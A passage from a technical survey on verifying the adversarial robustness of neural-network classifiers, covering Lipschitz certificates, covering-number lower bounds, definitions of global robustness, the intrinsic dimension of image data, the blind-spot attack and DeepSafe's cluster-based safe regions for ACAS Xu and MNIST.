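which is zero unless x is very close to z. Adding a large multiple of this function to one label's score changes the answer at z and leaves every score outside the small region as it was. For MNIST this takes 1,569 units, so someone could plant such an error on purpose. The construction proves only that hidden errors are possible. Finding out whether ordinary image classifiers have them takes experiments.

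Gourdeau and colleagues give a similar pair of functions that no amount of data can tell apart. Their inputs are strings of bits in which the first two bits are always equal and the rest are random. One function returns the first bit as the label, and the other returns the second. The functions agree on every input that occurs, but they disagree if one of the first two bits is flipped. Whatever classifier a learner picks, it is wrong under at least one of the functions for at least half the inputs, either on the input itself or on a version with one bit changed. This example is about correct labels rather than stable ones, but in both cases the missing information concerns inputs that nobody has checked.

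### Lipschitz constants and the black-box lower bound

To exclude a hidden spike like the one in G, we need a limit on how fast the scores can change. A function g has Lipschitz constant L if

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y in the domain.

A Lipschitz constant turns a check at one point into a certified ball. Suppose L is a Lipschitz constant for the difference between any two scores, and the network's margin at x is m. Moving the input a distance d shrinks the margin by at most Ld, so the label stays the same at every distance below m/L. With L = 10 and a margin of 1, a single run of the network certifies every radius below 0.1. Leino and colleagues obtain L by adding Lipschitz bounds for the two scores. They compute each bound by multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a distance.

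Suppose we want to find the maximum of g over the whole box. For example, g could be a wrong label's score minus the right label's score, so a positive maximum would mean there is an error. In the L-infinity norm, we can evaluate g at the ball centres of the earlier grid, with r = e/L. The true maximum is then at most e above the highest value on the grid. This takes m^d evaluations, where m = ⌈L/(2e)⌉.

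A black-box method, which uses only the values of g at points it chooses, cannot guarantee this accuracy with fewer than m^d evaluations. Suppose it makes fewer and gets 0 every time. Balls of radius e/L around the evaluated points are too few to cover the box, so some input z lies more than e/L away from all of them. The zero function fits the observed values, and so does L times the distance to the nearest evaluated point, which also has Lipschitz constant L and is greater than e at z. The observed values therefore don't determine whether the maximum is 0 or more than e.

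Choosing each point based on earlier results does not help, because every result is 0. Random points help little, since the peak could be in any of roughly (L/2e)^d places. The bound is classical in optimisation theory, where it is associated with A. G. Sukharev and Yurii Nesterov and usually given as order (L/e)^d. With L/e = 10, the exact number of points needed is the covering number for r = 0.1.

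### Reading the weights

Unlike a black-box method, a verifier has access to the network's weights, which distinguish a function that is 0 everywhere from one with a peak at z. The simplest case is a linear score, w₁x₁ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b. Setting each pixel to 1 if its weight is positive and to 0 otherwise gives the maximum over the entire box. This takes 784 comparisons and doesn't require evaluating the score on a grid of points.

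ReLU networks are harder, but the same approach can work. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with two inputs between 0 and 1. One ReLU unit receives x₁ + x₂, the other receives x₁ − x₂, and the network adds their outputs. The verifier passes the whole unit square through the network as a single shape. The first unit is always active, so the verifier treats it exactly. The second can be active or inactive, so the verifier replaces it with a sloping band that contains both cases. The resulting bounds place the output between 0 and 3 for every input.

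The true maximum is 2. One pass proves that the output never exceeds 3, but it cannot determine whether the output ever exceeds 2.5. Considering the cases x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ < x₂ separately would settle this, but it requires solving two problems instead of one. Since n units allow up to 2^n such cases, a verifier that avoids exponential growth in the number of inputs may still face it in the number of units. Avoiding the growth in inputs can still be worthwhile in practice. Athavale and colleagues report domain-wide verification for networks with up to 561 inputs, where a uniform cover at r = 0.1 would take about 10^392 balls.

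The connectedness argument applies to a classifier however we check it, even if we read its weights. No sound verifier can prove strict global robustness for a classifier with two labels, so we have to verify a different property.

### Definitions that a useful classifier can satisfy

Leino and colleagues treat abstaining as an extra label, ⊥, and require that

for every x₁ and x₂, if ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ r, then F(x₁) = F(x₂), or at least one of the two is ⊥.

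Inputs with different ordinary labels must then be more than r apart. Abstaining wherever the original network is not certifiably robust at radius r/2 is enough to build such a classifier. If two inputs within r of each other received different ordinary labels, their midpoint would lie within r/2 of both and would need both labels. Leino and colleagues point out that a classifier that always abstains trivially satisfies the definition. A proof is therefore informative only together with the classifier's accuracy on real data.

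The other repair uses the network's confidence. A function called softmax turns the scores s₁, s₂, … into positive numbers that add up to 1, by dividing each e^(s_i) by the sum of all of them. The confidence is the largest of these numbers. The 2024 paper by Athavale and colleagues defines confidence-based global robustness, for a threshold κ, as follows:

for every x and x′, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r and the confidence at x is above κ, then F(x) = F(x′).

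Every input that the network classifies with high confidence must therefore be locally robust, while inputs near the boundary are exempt if the confidence there is low. At the boundary two labels tie, so neither can have a confidence above 0.5. Whether the property holds at a given threshold depends on how quickly confidence rises on either side. If the difference between any two scores has Lipschitz constant L, an input within distance r of one with a different label has a margin of at most Lr, and its confidence is at most 1/(1 + e^(−Lr)). The property holds with this value as the threshold. For r = 0.1, the threshold is 0.73 if L = 10, but 0.99995 if L = 100. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) uses random samples to give a guarantee based on the same definition.

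Athavale and colleagues later found this requirement too strict for some networks. Suppose a network is 95% confident that a photograph shows a dog, and a small change makes it answer "cat" with 60% confidence. This violates the 2024 definition, even if the operator rejects every answer below 80%. Their 2026 paper therefore proposes a symmetric version, which forbids different labels only when the confidence is above κ at both inputs. An attacker could still lower the network's confidence below κ, but the operator would then reject the answer instead of accepting a wrong one.

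Their example is a classifier that takes one real number x and gives its two labels the scores x and 0. The label changes at x = 0, and the confidence reaches 0.75 at a distance of ln 3, about 1.10, on either side. Confident inputs with different labels are therefore at least 2 ln 3, about 2.20, apart, so the symmetric property holds at r = 1.5. The original property fails at that radius, because 1.1 is a confident input and −0.4, which is 1.5 away, has the other label.

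A network can also satisfy both definitions trivially, since confidence depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing every score by 100 changes no label but brings the confidences closer together. If a network has two labels whose original scores never differ by more than 10, no confidence would exceed 0.525 after the division. The network would then satisfy both definitions at κ = 0.6 for every radius, without being any more robust. A proof therefore needs to be accompanied by the share of realistic inputs whose confidence is above the threshold.

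### The charge that certification is futile

Izza and Marques-Silva draw a much harsher conclusion from the impossibility of strict global robustness. They argue that every classifier with two labels on real-valued inputs has a point where the label changes, and that the classifier is not locally robust there at any radius. They conclude that robustness "cannot be certified", that efforts to certify it are "necessarily futile", and that competition results showing networks to be robust are "necessarily incorrect".

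*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* illustrates this with a classifier trained on five numbers: 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. The classifier labels all five correctly and switches its answer at about 0.6946. It would pass a robustness test on the training data at every radius below 0.0054, the distance from 0.7 to the switch, but would fail at every radius if tested at the switch itself. The paper also describes a search for nearby inputs with different labels, which runs two copies of a network side by side. On 13 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with binarized units, the search always succeeded, taking between 0.13 and 158 seconds. The paper's 2025 conference version repeats the search on five ordinary networks. The search succeeded on three at every radius tried, down to 0.001, and hit the one-hour limit on the other two. The proof already guarantees that such pairs exist, so these experiments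 measure how hard they are to find. They do not show that the pairs are near realistic images.

The impossibility result is correct, and local certificates can still be true. A competition query specifies one input and one radius. In the five-number example, the label is constant within 0.2 of the training point 0.4, and the switch at 0.6946 is outside that range. A certified result would be incorrect only if read as a claim about all inputs.

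Part of the dispute is about how to read a sentence by Cohen and colleagues, who call a classifier certifiably robust if one can easily guarantee, for any input, that the prediction is constant "within some set around" it. Izza and Marques-Silva read this as strict global robustness with a fixed radius, but the wording also allows the set to vary from input to input. On that second reading, every input except those exactly on the decision boundary has some ball around it where the prediction is constant.

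Izza and Marques-Silva anticipate the reply that only realistic inputs matter. They object that researchers infer the distribution of inputs from a tiny fraction of the space, and that a distribution makes strange inputs unlikely without excluding them. Both objections are sound against claims of an absolute guarantee, but weaker against a bound on the probability of failure under an explicitly assumed distribution. Izza and Marques-Silva also describe abstaining as a move from checking a finished classifier to training for robustness. That is accurate, but it doesn't undermine the guarantee that the trained classifier then satisfies.

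In the 2025 version, certification efforts "can be ineffective" rather than futile, and the usual experiments are "inconclusive" rather than misguided. This more cautious wording fits the proofs better, because certificates at sampled inputs don't establish whether the whole classifier is robust.

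## Measurements and attacks on image data: what the balls miss

The counts so far are for the whole box, and nearly all of the box is static. One could reply that we need a guarantee only for inputs that a camera or scanner could produce. If those inputs form a small and simple part of the box, a manageable number of certified balls might cover them.

### The intrinsic dimension of images

A crumpled sheet of paper occupies three-dimensional space, but two coordinates are enough to locate any point on it. Similarly, a set of images may need fewer coordinates than each image has pixels. Handwritten digits differ in slant, size, stroke width and some other ways, while most changes to individual pixels only add specks. The intrinsic dimension k of a set of images is the number of coordinates needed to describe the set locally.

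Researchers estimate k from the distances between neighbouring images. On a flat sheet, doubling the distance from a point quadruples the area within reach. In a k-dimensional set, it multiplies the number of neighbours within reach by about 2^k. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, used an estimator based on the q nearest neighbours of an image:

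k ≈ (q − 1) / [ln(T_q/T₁) + … + ln(T_q/T_(q−1))],

where T_j is the L2 distance to the j-th nearest neighbour. They then combined the estimates for all images by averaging their reciprocals. With q = 2 and neighbours at distances 5 and 10, the formula gives 1.4. With distances 9.5 and 10 it gives 19.5, because in a high-dimensional set most of the neighbours lie at nearly the same distance.

As q rose from 3 to 20, the estimate rose from 7 to 13 for MNIST, from 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, and from 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs with 150,528 values each.

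To check the method on images, Pope and colleagues generated pictures of dogs with a network that turns 128 random numbers into an image. When they let only 10 of the numbers vary, so that k could be at most 10, the estimates settled near 10. This is good evidence that the method works on generated images, but nobody knows the true k for photographs, or whether photographs lie on a smooth surface at all. In preliminary tests, three rival estimators gave unreasonable values for some images.

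*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) estimated k for CIFAR-10 from how quickly the distance to the nearest training image shrinks as the training set grows. This different method gave about 28, slightly above the earlier range.

### The cost of covering realistic images

Covering a k-dimensional set takes on the order of (1/r)^k balls, so the exponent is k instead of d. The table lists the resulting counts for the lowest and highest estimates of k by Pope and colleagues, alongside the exact counts for the whole box in the L-infinity norm.

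| Images | r | k | (1/r)^k | Whole box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 7 to 13 | 10^7 to 10^13 | 10^548 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 7 to 13 | 10^15 to 10^28 | 10^1456 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 13 to 26 | 10^20 to 10^39 | 10^3699 |
| ImageNet | 8/255 | 26 to 43 | 10^39 to 10^65 | 10^181,254 |

The reduction is enormous, and for MNIST it might be enough. At one second per certificate, a single computer would need about four months to certify 10^7 balls, but more than 300,000 years for 10^13. The two counts differ only because the first uses 3 neighbours to estimate k and the second uses 20. For colour photographs, even the lowest estimate implies far too many balls to certify.

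The formula also leaves out a constant factor, which can be huge. The intrinsic dimension k determines only how fast the number of balls grows as r shrinks. A curve has k = 1, but if it passes through every corner of the box, covering it takes at least 2^d L-infinity balls of radius below 0.5.

Prach and Lampert's measurement includes this constant because it uses actual distances between photographs. They estimate that the training set would need at least 10^31 images for a new CIFAR-10 image to typically have a training image within an L2 distance of about 1. With k = 28, doubling the training set brings the nearest image only 2.4% closer. If the same rule held at shorter distances, a neighbour within 36/255, the L2 radius they use for certification, would require about 10^55 images.

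### Distances between classes

Finitely many certified balls can cover all realistic images only if the classes are separated. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measures how far apart the classes are in four image sets. For every image, they searched the training set for the nearest image with a different label. The table lists the smallest L-infinity distances they found, next to the usual experimental radius for each set. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains some of the ImageNet classes.

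| Images | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

Yang and colleagues set aside a few exceptions. In SVHN, for example, they excluded three of the 73,257 training images: a duplicate pair with conflicting labels and one very noisy picture.

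Every distance in the table is at least three times the usual radius r, and the centres of certified balls with different labels must be only 2r apart. In CIFAR-10 the balls could have radius 0.105, more than three times the usual 8/255.

Yang and colleagues prove that such a separation makes a robust and accurate classifier possible. Suppose each class includes every realistic image of its kind, the classes are more than 2r apart, and the classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. A cat picture is at distance 0 from the cat class and more than 2r from every other class. If the picture changes by at most r, it is still within r of the cat class and more than r from every other class, so the label stays "cat".

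Building this classifier requires every realistic image of every class, which no training set provides. A neural network of reasonable size may also be unable to approximate it. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that some well-separated sets require ReLU networks of exponential size, even for ordinary accuracy. This is a worst-case result, and Yang and colleagues built networks that were both accurate and robust on some of their image sets.

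Class separation is a poor guide to the best training radius. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) reports that the best overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from a training radius less than a fifth of the one based on class separation. On a two-dimensional dataset, the best radius was about twice the one based on class separation.

Classes can also be well separated while the samples within each class leave large gaps. Suppose each input is a single number, all cats lie between 0 and 0.4, and all dogs lie between 0.6 and 1. The classes are 0.2 apart, so balls of radius just under 0.1 are safe everywhere. If the only samples are a cat at 0.05 and a dog at 0.95, their balls still miss more than half of each class. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) raises the possibility that an image can likewise be far from every other class but also far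 from the other images in its own, sometimes even closer to an image of a different class than to those.

Yang and colleagues measured only collected images, so their results do not rule out two realistic images that look almost the same but belong to different classes. They argue that such pairs must be rare, because none appear in the test sets. That supports high robust accuracy on test images, but a cover of all realistic images would also have to account for the rare pairs.

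### The tube around the data

Even if the certified balls covered every realistic image, they would determine only the labels of those images, not their robustness. To prove every realistic image robust at radius r, the balls must cover all inputs within r of any realistic image.

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) studies this larger set, which it calls a tubular neighbourhood. Around a one-dimensional curve in ordinary space, it looks like a three-dimensional pipe. Similarly, the tube around a k-dimensional surface has all d dimensions of the input space, however small k is.

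Balls centred on the surface fill little of the tube when d is large. Suppose L2 balls sit in a row along a straight line, each just touching the next. They cover the whole line in any dimension, but they fill 79% of the tube around it in two dimensions, 67% in three, and 4.5% in 784.

The general theorem compares volumes, as in the bound for the whole box. N balls have a total volume of at most N V_d r^d. If A is the k-dimensional volume of the surface (its length if it is a curve, its area if it is a sheet), the tube has a volume of at least A V_(d−k) r^(d−k), provided that r is small enough for the tube not to run into itself. Dividing one by the other gives

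share of the tube filled ≤ N (V_d / V_(d−k)) r^k / A.

For large d, V_d / V_(d−k) is about (2π/d)^(k/2), so for a fixed number of balls the share shrinks towards zero as d − k grows.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell calculate how much of the tube around a flat k-dimensional surface balls fill when they sit on a regular grid, spaced just closely enough to cover the surface. In MNIST's 784 dimensions, the balls fill at most about 3 × 10^−7 of the tube for k = 7 and at most about 5 × 10^−11 for k = 13. For k = 13, covering the tube with balls of the same size would therefore take at least 20 billion times as many balls as the grid has, wherever we put them.

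The lower bound for the whole tube around a flat surface with sides of length 1 is about

N ≥ (√(d/2π) / r)^k.

The exponent is still k, so restricting the guarantee to realistic images and their surroundings avoids exponential growth in d, at least in this bound. But the base still depends on d, which multiplies 1/r by about 11 for MNIST and about 22 for CIFAR-10.

This may help explain why high ordinary accuracy is so much easier to reach than robustness. Pope and colleagues trained networks to tell two breeds of dog apart in generated images resized to between 16 and 256 pixels per side. Networks needed more examples to reach a given accuracy when the intrinsic dimension was higher, but image size made little difference. Ordinary accuracy depends only on images on the surface, where the extra pixels hardly matter, while robustness depends on the tube, which extends in all the extra directions.

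### Why nearest neighbours need fewer samples

The theorem limits how much space the balls can fill, but a classifier can also be correct outside them. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show this with the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training sample.

Let R be half the smallest distance between two classes, and suppose every realistic image has a training sample of its own class within distance s. We want correct labels throughout the tube of radius r, where r < R. Any input in the tube is at most r + s from a sample of the right class, so if each sample has a certified ball of radius R, the balls cover the tube as long as s ≤ R − r.

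The nearest-neighbour classifier needs only s ≤ 2(R − r). An input in the tube around the cats is at least 2R − r from every dog and at most r + s from the nearest cat sample, so the cat sample is closer whenever r + s < 2R − r. The inputs that take their label from a given sample form a long cell that extends from the surface about halfway to the other class in all d − k extra directions, so adding pixels doesn't reduce how well the cell fills the tube.

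Samples can therefore be about twice as far apart, so the number needed in k dimensions falls by a factor that grows exponentially with k. For two parallel flat surfaces, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that the ball method needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many samples. This factor is about 90 for k = 13 and 8,192 for k = 26.

The nearest-neighbour classifier avoids the dependence on d but not on k, because its samples must still come within s of every realistic image. The estimate of 10^31 photographs for CIFAR-10 applies to this kind of classifier.

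In the proof, the competing classifier is correct inside the balls and may do anything outside them. This is pessimistic for a trained network, which usually continues its pattern beyond the balls, but a list of certificates does not rule out such behavior.

The paper's experiments used networks from 2018. In one, the data lay on two parallel square sheets, 2 apart, in spaces of increasing dimension. Adversarial training repeatedly searched the ball around each training sample for the most damaging input and trained the network on it. With 450 samples and balls of radius 1, the balls covered both sheets. Attacks still succeeded with changes smaller than 1, and these changes became smaller as the dimension grew. Training on 6,498 samples helped, but the network was still less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 samples, which made no errors.

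The MNIST results are harder to interpret. Under changes of up to 0.5 per pixel, the nearest-neighbour classifier kept 78% accuracy while an adversarially trained network fell to 0%, but the attack had targeted the networks. An attack designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier fooled it and left the network's answers unchanged. No classifier can be robust at this radius, since changes of 0.5 can turn every digit into the same grey square.

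### The blind-spot attack

The sheets were artificial, but in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) looked for failures on realistic images that lie away from the training data.

They first measured how far each test image was from the training set. Pixel distances are a poor measure of similarity between photographs, so they compared the numbers that a late layer of a network computes from each image. If h(x) is this list of numbers, and x₁ to x₅ are the five training images whose lists are closest to it, the distance is

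D(x) = (‖h(x) − h(x₁)‖ + … + ‖h(x) − h(x₅)‖) / 5,

with L2 distances between the lists.

They then attacked adversarially trained networks at every test image the networks classified correctly. The attacks succeeded on 9.7% of these images for MNIST, 6.4% for Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and 37.9% for CIFAR-10. Within each dataset, the success rate tended to rise with the distance D. This correlation does not establish that distance from the training data makes the attacks succeed, because unusual images may be hard to classify for other reasons.

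For the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues altered the test images themselves. With pixel values running from −0.5 for black to 0.5 for white, they replaced each image x with

x′ = αx + β.

A value of α below 1 reduces the contrast, and a positive β brightens the image. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.15, white strokes stay white and the black background turns dark grey. People can still read the digit easily, and the network's accuracy barely changes. The attack then searches for an adversarial example near x′.

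Lower contrast brings the classes closer together by a factor of α, so Zhang and colleagues made a second, fairer count that included only attacks within αr. The table includes two defences with formal guarantees. Wong and Kolter's method trains a network so that a verifier can certify its training images. The method of Sinha and colleagues gives a guarantee about small shifts in the training distribution.

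| Training method and images | r | α, β | Accuracy on x′ | Success on x | Success on x′ | Success on x′ within αr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, MNIST | 0.3 | 0.9, 0 | 98.3% | 9.7% | 75.2% | 15.2% |
| Adversarial, MNIST | 0.3 | 0.7, 0.15 | 98.1% | 9.7% | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| Adversarial, Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.9, 0.05 | 86.2% | 6.4% | 62.6% | 55.95% |
| Wong and Kolter, MNIST | 0.1 | 0.9, 0.05 | 97.4% | 2.15% | 86.35% | 80.7% |
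| Wong and Kolter, Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.9, 0.05 | 79.2% | 6.85% | 69.95% | 65.2% |
| Sinha and colleagues, MNIST | 2 (L2) | 0.9, 0.05 | 98.4% | 12.2% | 58.9% | 45.6% |

None of this shows that a certificate was wrong. The transformation changes a pixel by at most (1 − α)/2 + β, and black pixels change by this maximum. For α = 0.9 and β = 0.05 the maximum is 0.1, so the altered digit lies on the edge of the ball of radius 0.1 around the original. If a verifier certified that ball, the certificate also determines the altered digit's label, but it does not guarantee robustness around that digit, because an arbitrarily small further change can leave the ball. The same is true of the adversarially trained MNIST network with r = 0.3, α = 0.7 and β = 0.15.

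The first row of the table also fits this explanation. With α = 0.9 and β = 0, the image moves by 0.05, so if the network was robust within 0.3 of the original, it is still robust within 0.25 of the altered image. The success rate falls from 75.2% to 15.2% when the limit drops from 0.3 to 0.27, so most of the adversarial examples were close to the limit, as we would expect if they lay just outside the original balls.

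Zhang and colleagues give a different explanation, that the altered images fall in regions where training data are scarce. Their own measurements only weakly support this. The altered images were hardly further from the training set than the originals, as measured by the distance D, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that D could not reliably detect them. It seems more likely that these networks were robust up to roughly the radius used in training and not far beyond it, so a slightly greyer background was enough to use up the margin.

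Either way, the attack found real failures on images that people would accept as ordinary digits. It was run on networks from 2018, and it does not measure how common such failures are among realistic images. Training on images with varied contrast might well remove this weakness. Zhang and colleagues accept that adding such images could remove some blind spots, but argue that nobody can list every variation of high-dimensional data in advance.

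### How much data robust learning needs

Collecting more samples could help if the balls around the available ones miss most realistic images, but robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, even for simple data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues had already proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). In their example, the number of extra examples needed grows roughly with the square root of the dimension d.

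Prach and Lampert construct a problem in which the amount of training data needed to learn a robust classifier grows exponentially with d, the number of coordinates in each input. All but the last coordinate are +1 or −1 at random, and an unknown rule assigns a label, also +1 or −1, to each combination of them. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny number.

Ordinary learning is easy, because the sign of the last coordinate is always the right label. But a tiny change can set that coordinate to 0, so a robust classifier has to use the other coordinates, which requires learning the rule. A perfectly robust classifier exists for any change smaller than 1. It rounds each of the other coordinates back to +1 or −1 and applies the rule.

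For a training set of 60,000 examples, the construction uses 23 coordinates. The first 22 have about 4.2 million combinations, so the training set contains at most 1.4% of them. If the rule is completely random, the examples contain no information about the other combinations, so any learner can only guess on those. Its average robust accuracy is therefore at most 50.7%.

The classes in this problem are well separated, since two inputs with different labels differ by 2 in at least one of the first 22 coordinates. Certified balls of radius just under 1 could surround all 60,000 samples without conflict and would still miss at least 98.6% of the data. The example's weakness is that its rule is random, while the labels of real images follow patterns that a network can learn. The theorem therefore proves only that separated classes and easy ordinary learning do not guarantee robust learning.

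Prach and Lampert also prove that exponentially many samples are always enough. If some classifier is robust at L-infinity radius r on all the data, then a nearest-neighbour classifier with

n ≥ 37 ⌈1/r⌉^d

random samples has an average robust accuracy of at least 99% at radius r/2. The proof cuts the box into ⌈1/r⌉^d cells with sides of at most r. A new input that shares a cell with a training sample is close enough to get the right label robustly, and with this many samples, at most 1% of new inputs land in a cell without one. For MNIST at r = 0.1, the formula asks for about 10^786 images. However, only cells that realistic images can fall into matter in the proof. If there were 10^13 of those, in line with the highest estimate of k, about 4 × 10^14 images would be enough.

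To test whether real images resemble the constructed problem, Prach and Lampert split CIFAR-10 images into 3,072 principal components, which are directions in pixel space ordered by how much the images vary along them. Leaving out the first 512 removes 98% of the variation, but an ordinary network trained on the rest still reached about 85% test accuracy. The last 1,024 components contain only 0.02% of the variation, and a network trained on them alone reached 39%, compared with 10% for guessing. Like the last coordinate in the theorem, these faint patterns help ordinary classifiers, but small changes can erase them.

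For a network with a fixed Lipschitz constant, the margin at an image is enough to give a certificate. When such networks were trained on CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy at L2 radius 36/255 by about 5 percentage points. More computing time on the same data helped much less. A single network design reached either 93.2% ordinary accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy, depending on the training objective, so the design was not the main obstacle.

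The trend covers only the tested sizes, and it cannot stay linear all the way to 100%. With up to a million extra generated images, the gains eventually shrank unless the network grew as well. The best result in the comparison was 78.1%, from a network that other researchers had trained with a million generated images.

The same experiments show that certified balls around training images reveal little about new images. One network, trained for a long time without random variations of the images, had certified balls of L2 radius 1, seven times the usual radius, around almost all of the training images. Yet its certified accuracy on test images was much worse at every radius. The training balls also don't explain the successes on test images. Prach and Lampert's estimates imply that a typical test image is about 9 away from the nearest training image, so a ball of radius 1 would rarely reach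 it. Their better networks could still certify around 62% of test images at radius 36/255 because the patterns they had learned extended well beyond the balls, but each of those images needed its own certificate.

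## Verification runs on clustered safe regions

A verifier can try to prove one label for a whole region around a group of similar inputs that share that label, instead of certifying each input separately. If it succeeds, the result is a safe region, meaning a set of inputs on which a verifier has proved the required label or property. In *DeepSafe*, Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) built candidate regions from labelled data for the aircraft system ACAS Xu and for MNIST, and tested them with the Reluplex verifier.

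### Building regions from labelled data

DeepSafe starts with k-means, a standard method for sorting points into a chosen number of clusters. K-means picks random centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the mean of its points. It repeats the last two steps until no point changes cluster.

Ordinary k-means ignores labels, so a cluster can contain points with different labels. Gopinath and colleagues start with as many clusters as there are labels. They then run k-means again inside each mixed cluster, splitting it into as many parts as it has labels, and repeat until every cluster has only one label. In their toy example of stars and circles in a plane, two mixed clusters become five single-label ones. Where the labels are closely mixed, the procedure produces many small clusters, some with a single point.

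The centroid of a cluster is the mean of its points. A ball around the centroid that reaches the furthest point would contain the whole cluster, but the true label might be different for inputs near the ball's edge. DeepSafe therefore sets the radius r to the average distance of the cluster's points from the centroid. This smaller ball leaves out some of the cluster's points. If the points fill a five-dimensional ball evenly, their average distance from the centre is 5/6 of the maximum, so the smaller ball has (5/6)^5, or about 40%, of the volume and of the points. A cluster with one point has r = 0 and produces no region.

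DeepSafe then ranks the clusters by density, defined as the number of points divided by the radius r, and ignores low-density clusters. This density is per unit of distance rather than volume, so doubling both the number of points and the radius leaves it unchanged, even though the volume of a five-dimensional ball grows 32 times.

The method assumes that every input in the smaller ball truly has the cluster's label, which a verifier cannot check. In the abstract of *DeepSafe*'s conference version, Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2018) describe the inputs in a safe region as "guaranteed to be classified correctly", but that holds only if the assumption is true. In the 2017 preprint, they acknowledge that the cluster and the network can agree on a wrong label if the data are unrepresentative.

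### One query for each wrong label

Suppose a cluster has label A and centroid c. For each wrong label B, Reluplex looks for an input x such that

‖x − c‖₁ ≤ r and the score of B at x is at least the score of A at x.

Here ‖x − c‖₁ is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences across coordinates. If no such input exists, the network does not rank B above A anywhere in the region. Gopinath and colleagues call this targeted robustness. The region is safe if the proof succeeds for every wrong label, which takes four queries for the five aircraft advisories and nine for the ten digits.

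Partial results can be useful too. For a car's traffic-light classifier, it may be very important that no green light in a region is classified as red, and much less important if some are classified as yellow.

The queries start with the wrong label with the highest score at the centroid. That label is the most likely to produce a counterexample, and Reluplex usually finds a counterexample faster than it proves that none exists. Small regions also make the proofs easier, because fewer of the network's ReLU units can switch between active and inactive within them.

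For the aircraft network, Gopinath and colleagues clustered the data by L2 distance, which Reluplex cannot encode, so they verified the L1 ball with the same centre and radius. This ball lies inside the cluster's L2 ball because the L1 distance between two inputs is always at least as large as the L2 distance. For example, two inputs that differ by 3 in one coordinate and 4 in another are 7 apart in L1 and 5 apart in L2. The preprint states this inequality the wrong way round, as L1 distance being at most L2 distance, but its conclusion is still right.

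However, in five dimensions, a complete proof for a cluster covers about 5% of the L2 ball that DeepSafe chose, because the proof covers an L1 ball of the same radius. An L1 ball of radius r has volume (2r)^d/d!, which is 0.267r^5 for d = 5, while the L2 ball has volume 5.26r^5. If the points fill the original ball evenly, using the average radius has already cut its volume to 40%, so the proof covers about 2% of the original.

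### Results on aircraft and digits

The aircraft data consisted of 2,662,704 labelled inputs for one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Clustering produced 7,100 clusters with more than one point, averaging 375 points each, and 146 single points. Gopinath and colleagues ran Reluplex on the 40 densest clusters, with a limit of 12 hours per cluster.

| Outcome | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Safe against all four wrong labels | 18 |
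| Safe against some labels, timed out on the rest | 9 |
| Timed out on every label | 3 |
| Counterexample found | 6 |

These add up to 36, and the preprint does not account for the other four.

The network's developers advised that a valid counterexample should share its heading angle and both aircraft speeds with nearby inputs that the network classifies correctly. For the six clusters with counterexamples, Gopinath and colleagues repeated the search with those three inputs fixed and varied only the distance and angle to the intruder. They tried fixing the inputs both at the centroid's values and at the most common combination in the cluster. In two clusters the counterexamples disappeared. The developers accepted those in the other four as valid but considered them border cases of little importance.

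The 18 safe clusters are 0.25% of all 7,246. Testing the 7,060 remaining clusters with more than one point, at up to 12 hours each, would take one computer up to 84,720 hours, or almost ten years. Several computers could share the work, but even a proof for every cluster would leave gaps, because the k-means cells fill the space and the balls inside them don't. L1 balls are also a poor shape for covering a box. At r = 0.1, covering [0,1]^5 takes at least 375,000 of them, compared with 3,125 cubes of side 0.2.

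DeepSafe leaves some of the gaps by design. Clusters usually end where data are sparse or where the labels change, and Gopinath and colleagues see little reason to require a constant label there. This is a sensible way to choose where to look for errors, but it means that the 18 proofs are evidence about the parts of the space where the network had the most training examples.

On MNIST, the 60,000 training images produced 4,524 clusters with more than one image and 3,029 single images. The multi-image clusters averaged only 13 images, so the data were far sparser than for the aircraft. Reluplex found a counterexample for each of the nine wrong labels in eight of the ten densest clusters. In the two densest, it found one for every wrong label except the one with the lowest score at the centroid.

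Gopinath and colleagues inspected these counterexamples as images and judged them genuine, including versions of a 1 that the network scored higher as an 8, a 4 or a 3. They were not surprised, since ordinary MNIST networks of that period were easy to fool. The regions may also have been hard to classify consistently, because the L1 distance adds up the differences in all 784 pixels. A ball of L1 radius 50, for instance, contains every image made by turning 50 black pixels white in the image at its centre, which is about enough to draw an extra stroke.

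Clustering reduces the number of proofs needed for a fixed dataset, since one region can replace hundreds of balls around individual inputs. The number of balls needed to cover the whole space still depends only on their shape and size.

### Splitting boxes according to the network's behaviour

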